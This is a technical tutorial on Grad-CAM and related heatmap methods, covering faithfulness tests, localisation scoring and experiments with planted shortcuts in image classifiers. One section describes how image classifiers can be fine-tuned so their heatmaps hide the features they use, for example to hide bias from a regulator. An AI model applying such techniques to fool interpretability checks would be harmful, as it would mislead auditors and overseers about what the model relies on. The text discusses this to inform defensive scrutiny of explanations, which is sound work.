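Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, built a full-size version of the worked example. They took a network much like VGG-16, with a last convolutional layer of 14 by 14 cells, permanently zeroed all the weights connecting the bottom nine rows of that layer to the rest of the network, and trained it on ImageNet. As a result, the bottom 54 rows of pixels in a 224-by-224 photograph, or 24% of the image, cannot affect any class score. The network still ranked the correct class in its top five for 87.0% of validation images, compared with 90.4% for the same network without the cut.

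The researchers made two sets of test images, each image with one object in the upper part and another of the same class in the strip at the bottom. They made one set by pasting together pairs of ImageNet photographs and the other with an image generator. A faithful map for the predicted class should have no heat in the strip.

Their measure, $\mu$, compares the strip with the whole map $\Lambda$:

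$$\mu = \frac{\lVert \Lambda_{strip} \rVert_2}{\lVert \Lambda \rVert_2}$$

Here $\lVert\cdot\rVert_2$ means squaring all the values, adding them up and taking the square root. This is not the share of the heat that falls in the strip, although it is easy to misread it that way. A map with the same heat everywhere would have a $\mu$ of about 0.49, the square root of 0.24. In a shorter version of the paper, *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls (Extended Abstract)*, the researchers give these averages, multiplied by 100:

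| Method | Pasted photographs | Generated images |
|---|---|---|
| HiResCAM | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| ScoreCAM | 19.9 | 18.5 |
| AblationCAM | 21.0 | 20.8 |
| Grad-CAM | 22.7 | 21.6 |
| XGradCAM | 23.8 | 22.8 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 28.8 | 28.5 |
| Opti-CAM | 32.7 | 32.0 |
| EigenCAM | 51.7 | 55.8 |

Every method except HiResCAM put heat on pixels that could not have affected the class score. Grad-CAM did better than an even spread of heat would have, while EigenCAM did worse, which makes sense because it extracts the main pattern in the feature maps and never uses the class score. HiResCAM's guarantee does not cover this network, which has several fully connected layers. It still gives zero heat to any cell with no connection to the score, because it multiplies each cell by its gradient, and the gradient of such a cell is always zero.

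Grad-CAM fails here for the same reason as in the two-by-two example. A filter that responds to fur responds to both dogs in the picture. The upper dog raises the score, so the filter's channel gets a positive weight. Grad-CAM applies that weight to the whole channel, so the map highlights the lower dog too. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove a version of this for an untrained network with one convolutional layer and one linear layer, where the linear layer has no connection to the lower half of the feature maps. With more than 20 filters and random weights, the expected heat is positive wherever the image is not blank, including the half that the network does not use.

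The set-up was very unfavourable to Grad-CAM because the network could not use part of the image, and that part contained a second object of the same class. Ordinary networks have no such blocked area, and photographs rarely have a second object placed that way. In a normal VGG-16, the final weights vary with position but are seldom all zero, so the errors should usually be smaller. The experiment proves that a map can highlight a region the network did not use, but it doesn't measure how often ordinary maps are wrong.

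### From a cell to a patch of the photograph

In the same experiment, the researchers cut off the bottom nine of the grid's 14 rows, or 64% of it, but only the bottom 24% of the image lost its influence. This is because the top five rows of cells respond to pixels as far down as the 170th row, although their position in the grid matches only the top 80.

The reason is that each cell depends on an area of the photograph much larger than the square it appears to cover. This area is the cell's receptive field. A 3 by 3 filter in the first layer takes in three pixels in each direction. A 3 by 3 filter in the second layer takes in three of those neighbouring results, which together depend on five pixels. Each further filter adds two more cells of whatever grid it works on, and each pooling step doubles the distance in pixels between neighbouring cells, so the later layers add much more than the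 early ones. For the five blocks of convolutional layers in VGG-16, including the pooling steps between them, the width of the receptive field in pixels is

$$1 + 5 + 10 + 28 + 56 + 96 = 196$$

The cells in the fifth row are centred about 72 pixels from the top, and adding 98, half of 196, gives the 170 pixels in the experiment. A cell near the middle of the grid can respond to about three quarters of the photograph.

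Pixels near the centre of a receptive field usually have more influence than those at its edge, because more paths through the filters start from them. This is why Grad-CAM maps line up with objects as well as they do. But the value of a cell over a cow may still depend partly on the surrounding grass, and vice versa. HiResCAM does not solve this problem, because its guarantee covers only which cells of the last layer contributed to the score, not which pixels determined those cells' values.

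Stretching the map to the size of the photograph adds another error. *SVD-Fusion CAM* points out that the hottest point of a map stretched by ordinary (bilinear) interpolation is always at the centre of a cell. An object that lies between the centres therefore cannot contain the hottest point. An object has to span two cells in each direction, or about four cells in all, to be sure of containing a centre. On a 7 by 7 grid, that is 8% of the photograph.

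The paper tested Grad-CAM on brain scans with an 8 by 8 grid. Pituitary tumours covered 0.9 cells on average, and the hottest point fell inside the tumour in only 1.3% of scans. For meningiomas, which covered about three cells, the figure was 46.9%. Tumour size did not fully explain the difference, since gliomas covered 2.5 cells but contained the hottest point in only 9.4% of scans, perhaps because the classifier also used the swelling around them.

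### Randomising the weights or the labels

Some heatmaps look convincing but hardly depend on the network. An edge detector, a simple filter that traces outlines in a photograph, can produce a picture much like a saliency map without any trained model. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed two checks to catch methods that produce such heatmaps.

One check replaces the network's trained weights with random numbers, one layer at a time from the last to the first, and recomputes the map at each stage. The network soon loses everything it learned, so a map that depends on what the network learned should change. The other check trains a second network on the same images with shuffled labels until it has memorised more than 95% of the labels, then compares its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

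Grad-CAM passed both checks. Its maps changed as the researchers randomised the weights, and became more disconnected when the labels were random. The checks were failed by Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the coarse Grad-CAM map by a detailed map from guided backpropagation. Guided backpropagation discards negative gradients at every ReLU on the way back to the pixels. Its map stayed almost the same however badly the researchers damaged the network, and so did the combined map. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM as essentially edge detectors.

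Judging such changes by eye is risky. With some methods, the bird in a photograph was still visible in the map after the researchers had randomised several blocks of the network, although the map's positive and negative values no longer matched the original. The result also depends on the measure used. On one network, a measure that compares the structure of two images gave Grad-CAM's maps about the same high similarity to the originals as the maps of the two methods that failed. Adebayo and colleagues still count Grad-CAM as having passed because of the other evidence.

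Passing the randomisation check shows that a map depends on the network's weights, but not that it depends on them in the right way. Grad-CAM passes despite its averaging fault. It computes channel weights from the network's gradients and applies them to cells where they don't belong, but randomising the network still changes the gradients and therefore the map. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* calls the check a necessary condition that even the most naive method should meet.

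Failing the weight check is not always conclusive either. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) describes an objection that the result depends on the images. Guided backpropagation passed when other researchers repeated the check with images that combined several objects or parts of objects.

More recent results differ between methods in the CAM family. *SVD-Fusion CAM* randomised only the final layer of a network trained on brain scans and compared the maps from before and after. It used rank correlation, which is 1 if the maps' cells keep the same order from lowest to highest value and 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

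| Method | Correlation after randomising the final layer |
|---|---|
| HiResCAM | 0.265 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.330 |
| XGrad-CAM | 0.487 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.683 |
| LayerCAM | 0.920 |
| Eigen-CAM | 1.000 |

Eigen-CAM does not use the final layer, so changing that layer cannot change its map. LayerCAM's map barely changed, although the network could no longer classify anything. Yet LayerCAM put its hottest point inside the tumour more often than any other established method in the comparison. This fits Cai's criticism of the method.

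### Maps for two classes on one photograph

*CASE* (Williamson, Ji and Dwyer, 2025) tested whether maps depend on the class by computing two for each photograph, one for the class with the highest score and one for the runner-up. The researchers kept the 5% of pixels with the highest values in each map and measured how much the two sets overlapped. A method passed if the median overlap was significantly below one half, which is a lenient standard. They tested four networks trained on ImageNet, each only on photographs it had classified correctly.

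Grad-CAM failed on ResNet-50, VGG-19 and ConvNeXt-Large. It passed on DenseNet-201 when Williamson and colleagues used the network's last convolution, but failed when they used the normalisation layer just before the final pooling. They suggest that the last convolution has sparser and more selective features. But each convolution in a DenseNet adds a few channels to those from earlier layers, and the last one supplies only 32 of the 1,920 channels that the network pools, so its map leaves out most of the evidence for either class. The map from the normalisation layer accounts for nearly the whole score.

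A map that fails this test may still be faithful. At the last layer of ResNet-50, Grad-CAM divides the class score exactly among the cells. If the maps for two similar bird species both cover the bird, both scores probably depend on it. The maps are then correct, but they don't show why the network chose one class over the other, which is what people usually want to know. Heat on a cow in the map for "cow" is weak evidence that the network recognises cows if the map for "horse" looks the same.

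Williamson and colleagues' own method, CASE, removes from the gradient whatever the class shares with the three classes the network most often confuses it with. CASE passed the test on all four networks. A Grad-CAM map for the difference between two class scores, as in the cow and horse example, serves a similar purpose.

### Models trained to give misleading maps

So far the network has been trained only to classify. Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, asked what happens if somebody wants the map to mislead. They imagine a developer whose model relies on race or sex and who, instead of removing the bias, alters the model to hide it from a regulator.

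The researchers trained three ImageNet networks a little further with an extra penalty based on the heatmap. One version of the penalty pushed the heat to the border of every image, and another pushed it away from the regions that had been hottest. Accuracy fell by only about two percentage points, and the heatmaps also changed on images that the researchers had not used for training. By their criteria, moving Grad-CAM's heat to the border succeeded on 89% of 10,000 validation images for VGG19, 97% for ResNet50 and 82% for DenseNet121. They also tried to swap the maps for "African elephant" and "fire truck" in images that contained both. This worked for most images with ResNet50 but hardly ever with DenseNet121.

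Heo and colleagues checked whether altered networks had really started to use the border by testing a DenseNet121 that they had altered to hide its hottest regions. It still relied on much the same parts of the image as before. They disturbed the image a little at a time, starting with the pixels that a given map marked as most important. When they followed the original network's map, the scores of both networks fell about equally fast. When they followed the altered network's own map, its score fell less than when they chose pixels at random.

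This is compatible with the guarantee for networks with global average pooling, which include ResNet50 and DenseNet121, because there are at least two ways around it. First, receptive fields are so large that a network can learn to carry information about an object in the middle of the photograph to cells at the border and compute the score there. The map then correctly shows which cells produced the score, but not which pixels the information came from. Second, a network can add the same amount at the border to the score of every class. This changes every map but no prediction, because predictions depend only on the differences between scores. *DiffGradCAM* (2025), which trains networks to produce maps that highlight the edges of the image, also connects the weakness to the use of a single class score.

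Heo and colleagues note that Grad-CAM could be manipulated even though it had passed the randomisation checks. *How to Manipulate CNNs to Make Them Lie* (2019) reaches a similar conclusion about attackers who have access to the model. For most people who inspect a classifier, a well-meant training objective that rewards heat on the object is a more common danger than deliberate fraud. Once training has optimised the map, the map is no longer independent evidence about the model. The pet classifier was trained this way, and its map kept most of the heat on the animal while the background decided the predictions.

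### Checks to run before reading a map

Most of these checks take a few minutes, and a person can do them before looking at where the heat falls:

1. **Find out what follows the chosen layer.** If it is global average pooling and one linear layer, Grad-CAM is exact for the cells of that layer. If it is a single fully connected layer without pooling, use HiResCAM. In any other case, compute both maps and treat regions where they disagree as unresolved.
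2. **Add up the heat before ReLU and rescaling.** Where one of the guarantees applies, the total should equal the class score minus the bias. If it does not, the code may be using the wrong layer, or a probability instead of the score.
3. **Count the cells that the object covers.** Multiply the object's share of the photograph by the number of cells in the grid. Below about four, the map is too coarse to separate the object from what lies next to it.
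4. **Randomise the final layer and recompute the map.** Do this for a few dozen images and compare the maps with a correlation, not by eye. If they hardly change, choose another method.
5. **Compute the map for the runner-up class.** If it looks like the map for the prediction, use the difference between the two scores to see what decided between them.
6. **Ask how the model was trained.** If the training objective included heatmaps, or if someone had a reason to make the maps look good, rely on changes to the image instead.

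## Scoring a map against the outline of the object

People can judge a handful of heatmaps by eye, but they need a numerical score to compare hundreds of maps or two classifiers. They usually compare each map with an object mask, a labelled outline of the object, and average the results over many images. Many datasets have only bounding boxes, which take less work to draw but include some background, such as the grass in the corners of a box around a cow, as part of the object.

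### Four measures

The worked example with two channels gave this Grad-CAM map for "cow":

$$L = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1.5\end{pmatrix}$$

Suppose that the object mask covers exactly the top left cell, where the animal is.

The simplest measure is the pointing game, which *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (2016) introduced. A map scores a hit if its hottest point lies on the object and a miss otherwise. The hottest cell here is on the grass, so this map scores a miss.

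Object share, the fraction of the positive heat inside the mask, can be written as

$$\text{object share} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} L_{ij}M_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} L_{ij}}$$

where $M_{ij}$ is 1 on the object and 0 elsewhere. In the example this is 1 / 2.5, or 40%. *Score-CAM* (2019) proposed the measure under the name "energy-based pointing game", and papers often shorten this to EPG or EBPG.

Measuring overlap requires turning the map into a region made up of the cells above a threshold, such as half the map's maximum. Intersection over union (IoU) is the area shared by the region and the mask, divided by the total area they cover together. Here half the maximum is 0.75, so both hot cells are included. One of them is on the object, so the IoU is 0.5.

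The last measure compares the mean heat of a cell on the object with that of a cell on the background. Hundal, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *CAMAL*, write the two means as

$$\alpha = \frac{\sum_{i,j} H_{ij}M_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} M_{ij}} \qquad \beta = \frac{\sum_{i,j} H_{ij}(1-M_{ij})}{\sum_{i,j} (1-M_{ij})}$$

where $H$ is the map rescaled to run from 0 to 1. In the example, $\alpha$ is 0.67 and $\beta$ is 0.33, so the difference is 0.33.

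| Measure | Example map | Uniform map |
|---|---|---|
| Pointing game | miss | depends on how ties count |
| Object share | 40% | 25% |
| IoU at half the maximum | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Difference in mean heat | 0.33 | 0 |

The same map fails the pointing game but scores better than a uniform map on every other measure, so someone who chose the measure after seeing the results could report either a failure or a success.

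Larger grids show more clearly what each measure misses. Take a 7 by 7 map in which a cow covers four cells:

| Heat | Peak | Object share | IoU | Difference in means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 on one cow cell, 0 elsewhere | hit | 100% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 on all four cow cells, 0.1 elsewhere | hit | 47% | 1 | 0.9 |
| 0.6 on all four cow cells, 1 on one background cell | miss | 71% | 0.8 | 0.58 |

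IoU and the difference in means both penalise the first map for leaving out most of the cow. That matters for cutting the cow out of the photograph, but not for finding out whether the classifier used the grass. In the second map, faint heat over a large background adds up to more than half the total, and only the object share reflects this. A watermark or a metal token might produce a map like the third, which only the pointing game scores badly. Hundal and colleagues criticise the pointing game for missing heat on misleading regions. This is a fair objection when the peak is on the object, but the averages can hide a small, intense spot just as easily. For the object-or-background test, it makes sense to report object share and the pointing game together.

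### What a map would score by chance

A uniform map has an object share equal to the fraction of the image that the object fills. A share of 60% is therefore high for a small bird but low for a cow that fills 70% of the frame. *SVD-Fusion CAM* divides the object share by that fraction and calls the result lift. The example map has a lift of 0.4 / 0.25 = 1.6, and a uniform map has a lift of 1.

A weak result can sound strong when it is reported as lift. On brain scans, Grad-CAM had a typical lift of 1.65. For a tumour that fills 4% of the scan, that would put only 6.6% of the heat on the tumour. The maximum lift also depends on the object's size. It is 25 for that tumour but only 2 for an object that fills half the image, so it is safest to compare lifts between objects of similar size.

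Photographers tend to put their subject in the middle, so a map can also score well just by highlighting the centre. *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* tested this with a baseline that always points at the centre of the image. It hit the object 69.5% of the time on PASCAL VOC 2007, compared with 80.8% for CAM on the GoogLeNet network. On COCO, which has more crowded scenes, the baseline scored 27.7% and CAM 41.6%. The paper also reports results on a harder subset of VOC, in which the target fills less than a quarter of the image and another kind of object is present. On that subset the baseline scored 42.6% and CAM 61.9%, a wider gap than on the full set.

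Scoring also needs a rule for ties. *Playing the network backward* (2026) points out that Quantus, a software library for evaluating heatmaps, counts a hit if any pixel with the highest value is on the object. A uniform map would therefore hit every time, and blocky maps have an advantage over fine ones because their highest value can cover hundreds of pixels. When the researchers averaged all maps over the same 16-by-16-pixel squares, the leading methods' scores became closer, and Grad-CAM was among the best on ResNet-50.

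### Choosing the threshold

IoU can change abruptly with the threshold. In the two-by-two example, it is 0.5 with a threshold of half the maximum, but above two thirds of the maximum only the grass cell remains and the IoU falls to 0.

*Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2020) found that the best threshold varied widely between datasets and networks. At a fixed threshold, a method can appear to locate objects better merely because its maps are more spread out, but this advantage disappears when each method uses its own best threshold. The paper recommends scoring maps by the area under the precision-recall curve, which doesn't depend on a single threshold. Each point on the curve gives the precision (the fraction of highlighted pixels that are on the object) and the recall (the fraction of the object's pixels that are highlighted) at one threshold.

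Anyone who wants a single threshold should choose it on images that aren't used for scoring. *SVD-Fusion CAM* chose its method's settings on 744 brain scans and reported results on 859 different ones.

Many benchmarks add a second threshold by counting a predicted box as correct if its IoU with the true box is at least 50%. *A Realistic Protocol for Evaluation of Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2024) notes that an IoU of 49.9% then scores the same as an IoU of 1%. It gives the example of a method that located 98.45% of birds by this standard, which suggests that the problem is solved, although the method's IoU was only 73.12%.

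### Which images, and how many

Alcaraz Machado and Rodríguez Blanco (2026), in *endoExplain*, trained networks to recognise polyps in colonoscopy images and compared several kinds of heatmap with 1,000 outlines of polyps. They set the main analysis to images that the classifier gave a score of at least 0.90, after adjusting the scores to match observed frequencies better on separate data. Only 172 images qualified. They also report the results for all 1,000. The table gives the percentage of maps whose peak missed the polyp, with 95% confidence intervals:

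| Map | 172 high-score images | All 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 50.6 (43.0–58.1) | 76.4 (73.8–79.0) |
| HiResCAM | 5.8 (2.3–9.3) | 40.2 (37.2–43.1) |
| Centre of the image | 47.1 (39.5–54.7) | 51.9 (48.9–55.1) |
| Random | 82.6 (76.7–87.8) | 83.2 (80.9–85.5) |

The centre baseline, which points at the middle of the image, does as well as the first row on the high-score images and far better on the full set, so the first row does not show that the classifier finds the polyp about half the time. It also does not show that the classifier ignores polyps, because HiResCAM maps of the same network and images nearly always peak on the polyp when the score is high.

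The two columns differ partly because the classifier was trained mostly on a different kind of polyp. Of the 721 polyp images in its training set, 702 showed polyps that doctors had lifted and dyed before removal, while the 1,000 outlined polyps were ordinary ones. The high-score images show what the network uses when it is confident, while the full set also includes the many polyps it hardly recognised.

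Researchers often leave out images for convenience. *SUNY* (2023) scores only correctly classified images with a single bounding box, and *Score-CAM* also drops images in which the object fills more than half the frame. Dropping large objects is reasonable, because almost any map does well on them. Dropping wrong predictions is riskier when looking for shortcuts, because it removes images such as a cow on a beach that the classifier gets wrong because it relies on grass. It is better to score correct and incorrect predictions separately.

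The number of images determines how precise the result can be. For a hit rate $p$ measured on $n$ independent images, the 95% confidence interval is roughly

$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With 172 images and a rate near one half, the margin is about 7.5 percentage points either way, in line with the table. With 20 images it is 22 points, too wide to distinguish most classifiers from the centre baseline. Object share is not a yes-or-no result, so it needs another method, such as the bootstrap. The bootstrap draws a new set of the same size at random from the images, with repeats allowed, and recomputes the average. Repeating this thousands of times shows how much the average varies. Both methods assume the images are independent. Alcaraz Machado and Rodríguez Blanco warn that their intervals may be too narrow because they could not tell which frames came from the same patient.

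The intervals also leave out differences between training runs. The researchers trained nine networks, using three architectures and three random starting points for each. Across the nine networks, Grad-CAM's peak missed the polyp in 10.5% to 93.0% of the same 172 images.

### Localisation benchmarks

*Grad-CAM* includes two localisation experiments. One is the box-drawing test on ImageNet that Selvaraju and colleagues also used to compare maps with and without ReLU. They kept the parts of each map above 15% of its maximum, and counted an answer as correct only if the class and the box were both right. With the network's first guess, Grad-CAM on VGG-16 had an error of 56.51%, against 57.20% for CAM on the retrained network. With five guesses, CAM did better, at 45.14% against 46.41%.

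Grad-CAM narrowly beat CAM on the first guess because its network classified more photographs correctly, not because its maps were better. Grad-CAM's network, VGG-16, got the class right for 69.6% of photographs. Both the class and the box were right for 43.5% of photographs, or 62% of those it classified correctly. For CAM, the share was 64%.

In the other experiment, Selvaraju and colleagues modified the pointing game. They computed maps for the network's five most likely classes and rejected a class if its map's highest value was below a threshold. Rejecting a class that was absent from the photograph counted as a hit. Grad-CAM scored 70.58% and c-MWP, a method from the paper that introduced the pointing game, scored 60.30%. These scores are not comparable with those from the ordinary game, in which classes can't be rejected. The modified game also requires maps on a common scale.

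*Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization* found that only one of six later methods beat CAM on ImageNet at drawing boxes from class labels alone. CAM averaged 62.4%, and the better method led by 0.2 points. The comparison used maps for the true class, so that classification errors did not count, and gave every method the same data for choosing its settings. A blob of heat placed at the centre of every image scored 48.9%. Earlier papers had reported steady progress, with scores for one network on ImageNet rising from 58.7% for CAM in 2016 to 63.0% for a successor in 2018.

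*Rethinking Explainer Trust* (Somani and Prasad, 2025) measures coverage, the fraction of the object that a map highlights, and spill, the fraction of the highlighted area that lies outside the object. On PASCAL VOC, Grad-CAM covered only 50–60% of the object on average and often missed limbs. These coverage figures use outlines from SAM2, a segmentation model, instead of hand-drawn ones. LIME and SHAP, which estimate the importance of image segments by altering them, often had a spill of 30% or more. The paper also reports an IoU of 0.70 for Grad-CAM on the same dataset. IoU can't exceed coverage for the same mask and threshold, so the two results must come from different masks, thresholds or ways of averaging.

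Some new methods report much better localisation. On brain scans, the peak of the *SVD-Fusion CAM* map fell on the tumour in 43.3% of cases, against 25.4% for HiResCAM, the strongest established method in the comparison. The gain was smaller on PASCAL VOC, where the objects are larger. Hundal and colleagues instead trained the classifier so that its Grad-CAM maps matched object masks. On pet photographs, a Swin Transformer trained this way reached an IoU of 73.2%, against 5.1% for one trained with rougher regions proposed by another model. The two networks had similar classification accuracy, at 90.6% and 91.5% respectively.

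### Why good localisation is not faithfulness

A classifier may need only part of an object. If a cow's head is enough to tell it from every other class, a faithful map highlights the head, and its IoU with the outline of the whole cow is low. A map that fills the outline would score higher but misrepresent what the classifier uses.

Faithful maps can also include the background. *Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization* gives the example of ducks, whose photographs show a lot of water but little of the ducks' feet. Suppose the probability that an image shows a duck is 0.6 given a patch of water and 0.4 given a patch of webbed feet. If a map has these values, any threshold low enough to include the feet also includes the water. The paper proves that a threshold can separate the object from the background perfectly only if every feature of the object is at least as strongly associated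 with the class as every feature of the background.

*SVD-Fusion CAM* shows that discarding information about the network can improve localisation. HiResCAM uses the full gradients, while the new method keeps only the few strongest patterns in them. The strongest pattern holds 30–35% of the gradients' energy (the sum of their squares). Applied to the same single layer, the new method had a lift of 2.19 on brain scans, compared with 2.02 for HiResCAM. The researchers describe this as trading fidelity to the gradient for more concentrated heat.

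Eigen-CAM, which does not use the class score, had the highest average IoU on the full set of colonoscopy images. But when Alcaraz Machado and Rodríguez Blanco erased the part of each image under the hottest fifth of its Eigen-CAM map, the score for "polyp" rose slightly on average, whereas erasing random areas of the same size lowered it. The high overlap is no evidence that the network used those regions, although the erasure test does not prove that it ignored them, because erasing pixels creates unnatural images.

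A model's reliance on the background can also change without any change in object share. Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues (2025), in *AIM*, trained networks with an added component that masks out parts of the feature maps. They tested them on two versions of Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. In training, the background always matches the type of bird in the first version and usually matches it in the second. On the first version, one setting of the method raised accuracy on the hardest combination of bird and background from 39.6% to 77.1%, while the object share of the Grad-CAM maps stayed at 57.2%. On the second, the same setting raised this accuracy from 81.6% to 90.7%, but the object share fell from 68.3% to 63.0%. The other three settings improved both measures on both versions, so object share carries some information about shortcuts, but someone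 relying on it alone would have missed the improvement from the first setting.

To score faithfulness, researchers need images for which they know what evidence the network uses, and an outline of the object does not show this. *Exploring SAIG Methods for an Objective Evaluation of XAI* (Miró-Nicolau, Moyà-Alcover and Arias-Duart, 2026) reviews sixteen attempts to build such tests for images. In one, researchers pasted objects into scenes, such as a dog into a bedroom, and trained one network to name the object and another to name the scene. Heat on the dog is correct for the first network and a mistake for the second, even though the image and the outline are the same. The sixteen studies do not agree on which heatmap method is best.

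## Trying the test on models with a known shortcut

Researchers can plant a shortcut in the training data so that they know what a network uses. They add a marker, such as a small white square, to the training images of one class, then train a network on the full training set. Because the marker predicts the label perfectly, the network usually learns to rely on it. They train a second network on the same images without the marker and compute heatmaps for both. If the test works, only the first network's heatmaps should show heat on the marker.

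The first network is a positive control, where the test should find a shortcut, and the second is a negative control, where it should find none. With only the first network, heat might appear on the marker just because bright squares attract it, as watermarks did in the *Feature salience* experiment.

### A white square in the corner

Birchfield gives a small worked example. He trained a network to tell cats from automobiles, using 300 photographs of each from CIFAR-10, a collection of images only 32 pixels wide. For a second network, he added a white square of 5 by 5 pixels to the top left corner of every automobile in the training set and left the cats as they were. He then measured the accuracy of both networks with and without the square:

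| Network | Clean test images | Marked test images |
|---|---|---|
| Trained without the square | 86.5% | 83.5% |
| Trained with the square | 63.0% | 98.0% |

The marked test set presumably has the square only on the automobiles, because a network that had learned "white square means automobile" would misclassify cats that had the square too. On the marked test set, the second network looks like the better classifier. Without the square, its accuracy falls by 35 points, to not much better than chance.

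Birchfield then counted how often a map's hottest point fell inside the square's 25 pixels, which make up 2.4% of the image. He did this for Grad-CAM and for the older kind of saliency map, made from pixel gradients.

| Network | Test images | Pixel gradients | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained without the square | marked | 0% | 0% |
| Trained with the square | marked | 96% | 100% |
| Trained with the square | clean | 56% | 92% |

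On marked images, Grad-CAM separated the two networks perfectly. The heatmap's peak never fell on the square in the network that had not learned to use it, so brightness alone cannot explain the heat on the square in the other network. This was an easy case, though, because the square was bright and always in the same place, and Birchfield knew which 25 pixels to check.

### Heat on a marker that is not there

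The last row of the table is harder to explain. Clean images have no square, yet Grad-CAM's peak was still in the empty corner 92% of the time. Birchfield attributes this to the network being anchored to that spot regardless of what is there. He concludes that Grad-CAM is the more trustworthy detector when the shortcut is not visible in the image.

Pixel gradients could easily produce such heat. They show what would change the score, and turning those pixels white would change it a great deal. In a Grad-CAM map, however, a cell can be hot only if some filter responds there. At least three things could put the peak in an empty corner:

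- **The filter responds to ordinary corners.** Convolutional networks often pad the edges of an image with zeros. The corner of a bright photograph then has black on two sides, much like the corner of a white square. In this case the map is right, and the corner did raise the score.
- **The missing square is evidence for "cat".** The network may have learned that a corner without a square belongs to a cat. A map for "cat" would then correctly highlight the corner.
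- **The map is blank.** A network that relies on the square may find nothing in a clean image that raises the "automobile" score, and ReLU then leaves a map of zeros. Common functions for finding a maximum return the first of several equal values, which on a blank map is the top left pixel. That pixel is inside the square's old position.

Counting the blank maps would show whether the last explanation matters. Retraining with the square at the bottom right would too, because peaks from blank maps would stay at the top left. It would also help to know how often the original network's peak falls in the corner of clean images, which Birchfield does not report.

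The answer matters to anyone who doesn't know about the square and has only clean images. They would have good reason to investigate if the map showed strong heat on an empty corner, but much less reason if it were blank.

### A marker that Grad-CAM missed

MICCAI's *When Explanations Lie*, a tutorial for students of medical imaging, describes a similar experiment with a very different result. The experiment uses 64-pixel-wide chest X-rays of children, each with a bright 8-by-8-pixel square in the top left corner if the child has pneumonia and in the bottom right corner if not. A network trained on these images scored 100% on test images with the square and 67.1% on test images without it. About 62.5% of the test images show pneumonia, so always predicting "pneumonia" would have scored nearly as well on the images without the square.

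For one marked X-ray of a child with pneumonia, the tutorial gives the share of each map's heat that fell on the square:

| Method | How it works | Heat on the square |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | covers one patch at a time and records the fall in probability | 100% |
| Integrated Gradients | adds up pixel gradients on a path from a plain grey image to the real one | 57% |
| SmoothGrad | averages pixel gradients over noisy copies of the image | 27% |
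| Pixel gradients | measures the effect of a small change in each pixel | 26% |
| Grad-CAM | weights and adds feature maps | 2% |

The square covers 1.6% of the image, so Grad-CAM did hardly better than a uniform map. Yet the square determined the prediction, since filling both corners with grey lowered the probability of pneumonia from almost 1 to 0.40.

MICCAI blames the coarse grid, on which small marks can blur or disappear. The averaging of gradients is another possible cause, because the same square appears in both classes and only its position separates them. Suppose that one channel responds to the square and that the final layer has a separate weight for each cell. For "pneumonia", the feature map and the weights might be

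$$A = \begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix} \qquad w = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&-1\end{pmatrix}$$

The score of 4 comes entirely from the square. But the four gradients are 1, 0, 0 and −1, which average to zero, so Grad-CAM gives the channel no weight and the map is blank. HiResCAM, which doesn't average the gradients, puts a heat of 4 in the top left cell.

This can happen only if the layers after the feature maps retain information about position. The tutorial's network probably has such layers, since the code that creates it requires the image size, which a network with global average pooling would not need. A HiResCAM map of the same X-ray would help distinguish the two causes. If it highlighted the square, the averaging would be the cause. If it also missed the square, the grid would be the likelier cause.

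Birchfield's figures deserve more weight than the tutorial's because they come from a test set rather than a single image. The two results are also compatible, since only one class had the square in Birchfield's experiment, so there was nothing to cancel. Success with one network and marker does not guarantee success with another, which is a good reason to run the controls on the architecture one plans to inspect.

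### Tags, stripes and blur

In both experiments, the people measuring the heat knew where the marker was. Someone inspecting a real classifier usually doesn't know what the shortcut is, or whether there is one. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied this situation in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They tested four kinds of saliency map (pixel gradients, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation) but not Grad-CAM, so their results are only indirect evidence about Grad-CAM.

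The researchers trained networks on three tasks: estimating a child's developmental stage from a hand X-ray, grading arthritis from a knee X-ray, and recognising ten breeds of dog. In each task, they added one of three signals to images in a single class: a hospital tag reading "MGH", a pattern of vertical stripes, or a blurred background. The tag and the stripes are easy to see, but the researchers class the blur as non-visible.

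To confirm that a network had learned the signal, they defined a spurious score. If $j$ is the class with the planted signal, the score is

$$P(\text{prediction with the signal added is } j \mid \text{prediction without it is not } j)$$

Suppose a network labels 200 hand X-rays as something other than "pre-puberty", and adding the tag changes 180 of those labels to "pre-puberty". Its spurious score is then 0.9. Adebayo and colleagues counted a network as relying on a signal if its score was above 0.85, and as normal if its score was below 0.1 for every class and all three signals. Computing the score requires no heatmap, so heatmaps can be tested against it.

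They then compared pairs of maps using structural similarity, a measure that equals 1 for identical images. By their rule of thumb, 0.2 to 0.4 means weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 moderate and above 0.75 high. They made four comparisons:

- **Known signal.** Compare the shortcut network's map of a marked image with an ideal map that has all its heat on the signal. A high value is good.
- **Unknown signal.** Compare the maps of the shortcut network and a normal network for the same clean image. A high value is bad, because somebody with only clean images would notice nothing unusual.
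- **False alarm.** Compare the maps of the two networks for the same marked image. A high value is bad, because the normal network then seems to use the signal as well.
- **False alarm against the ideal.** Compare the normal network's map of a marked image with the ideal map for the shortcut network. A high value is again bad.

The table gives the lowest and highest averages across the three tasks. It lists guided backpropagation separately because its results differ from the rest.

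| Signal and measure | Three other methods | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|
| Tag, known signal | 0.47–0.79 | 0.76–0.88 |
| Tag, unknown signal | 0.32–0.42 | 0.64–0.75 |
| Tag, false alarm | 0.45–0.68 | 0.68–0.73 |
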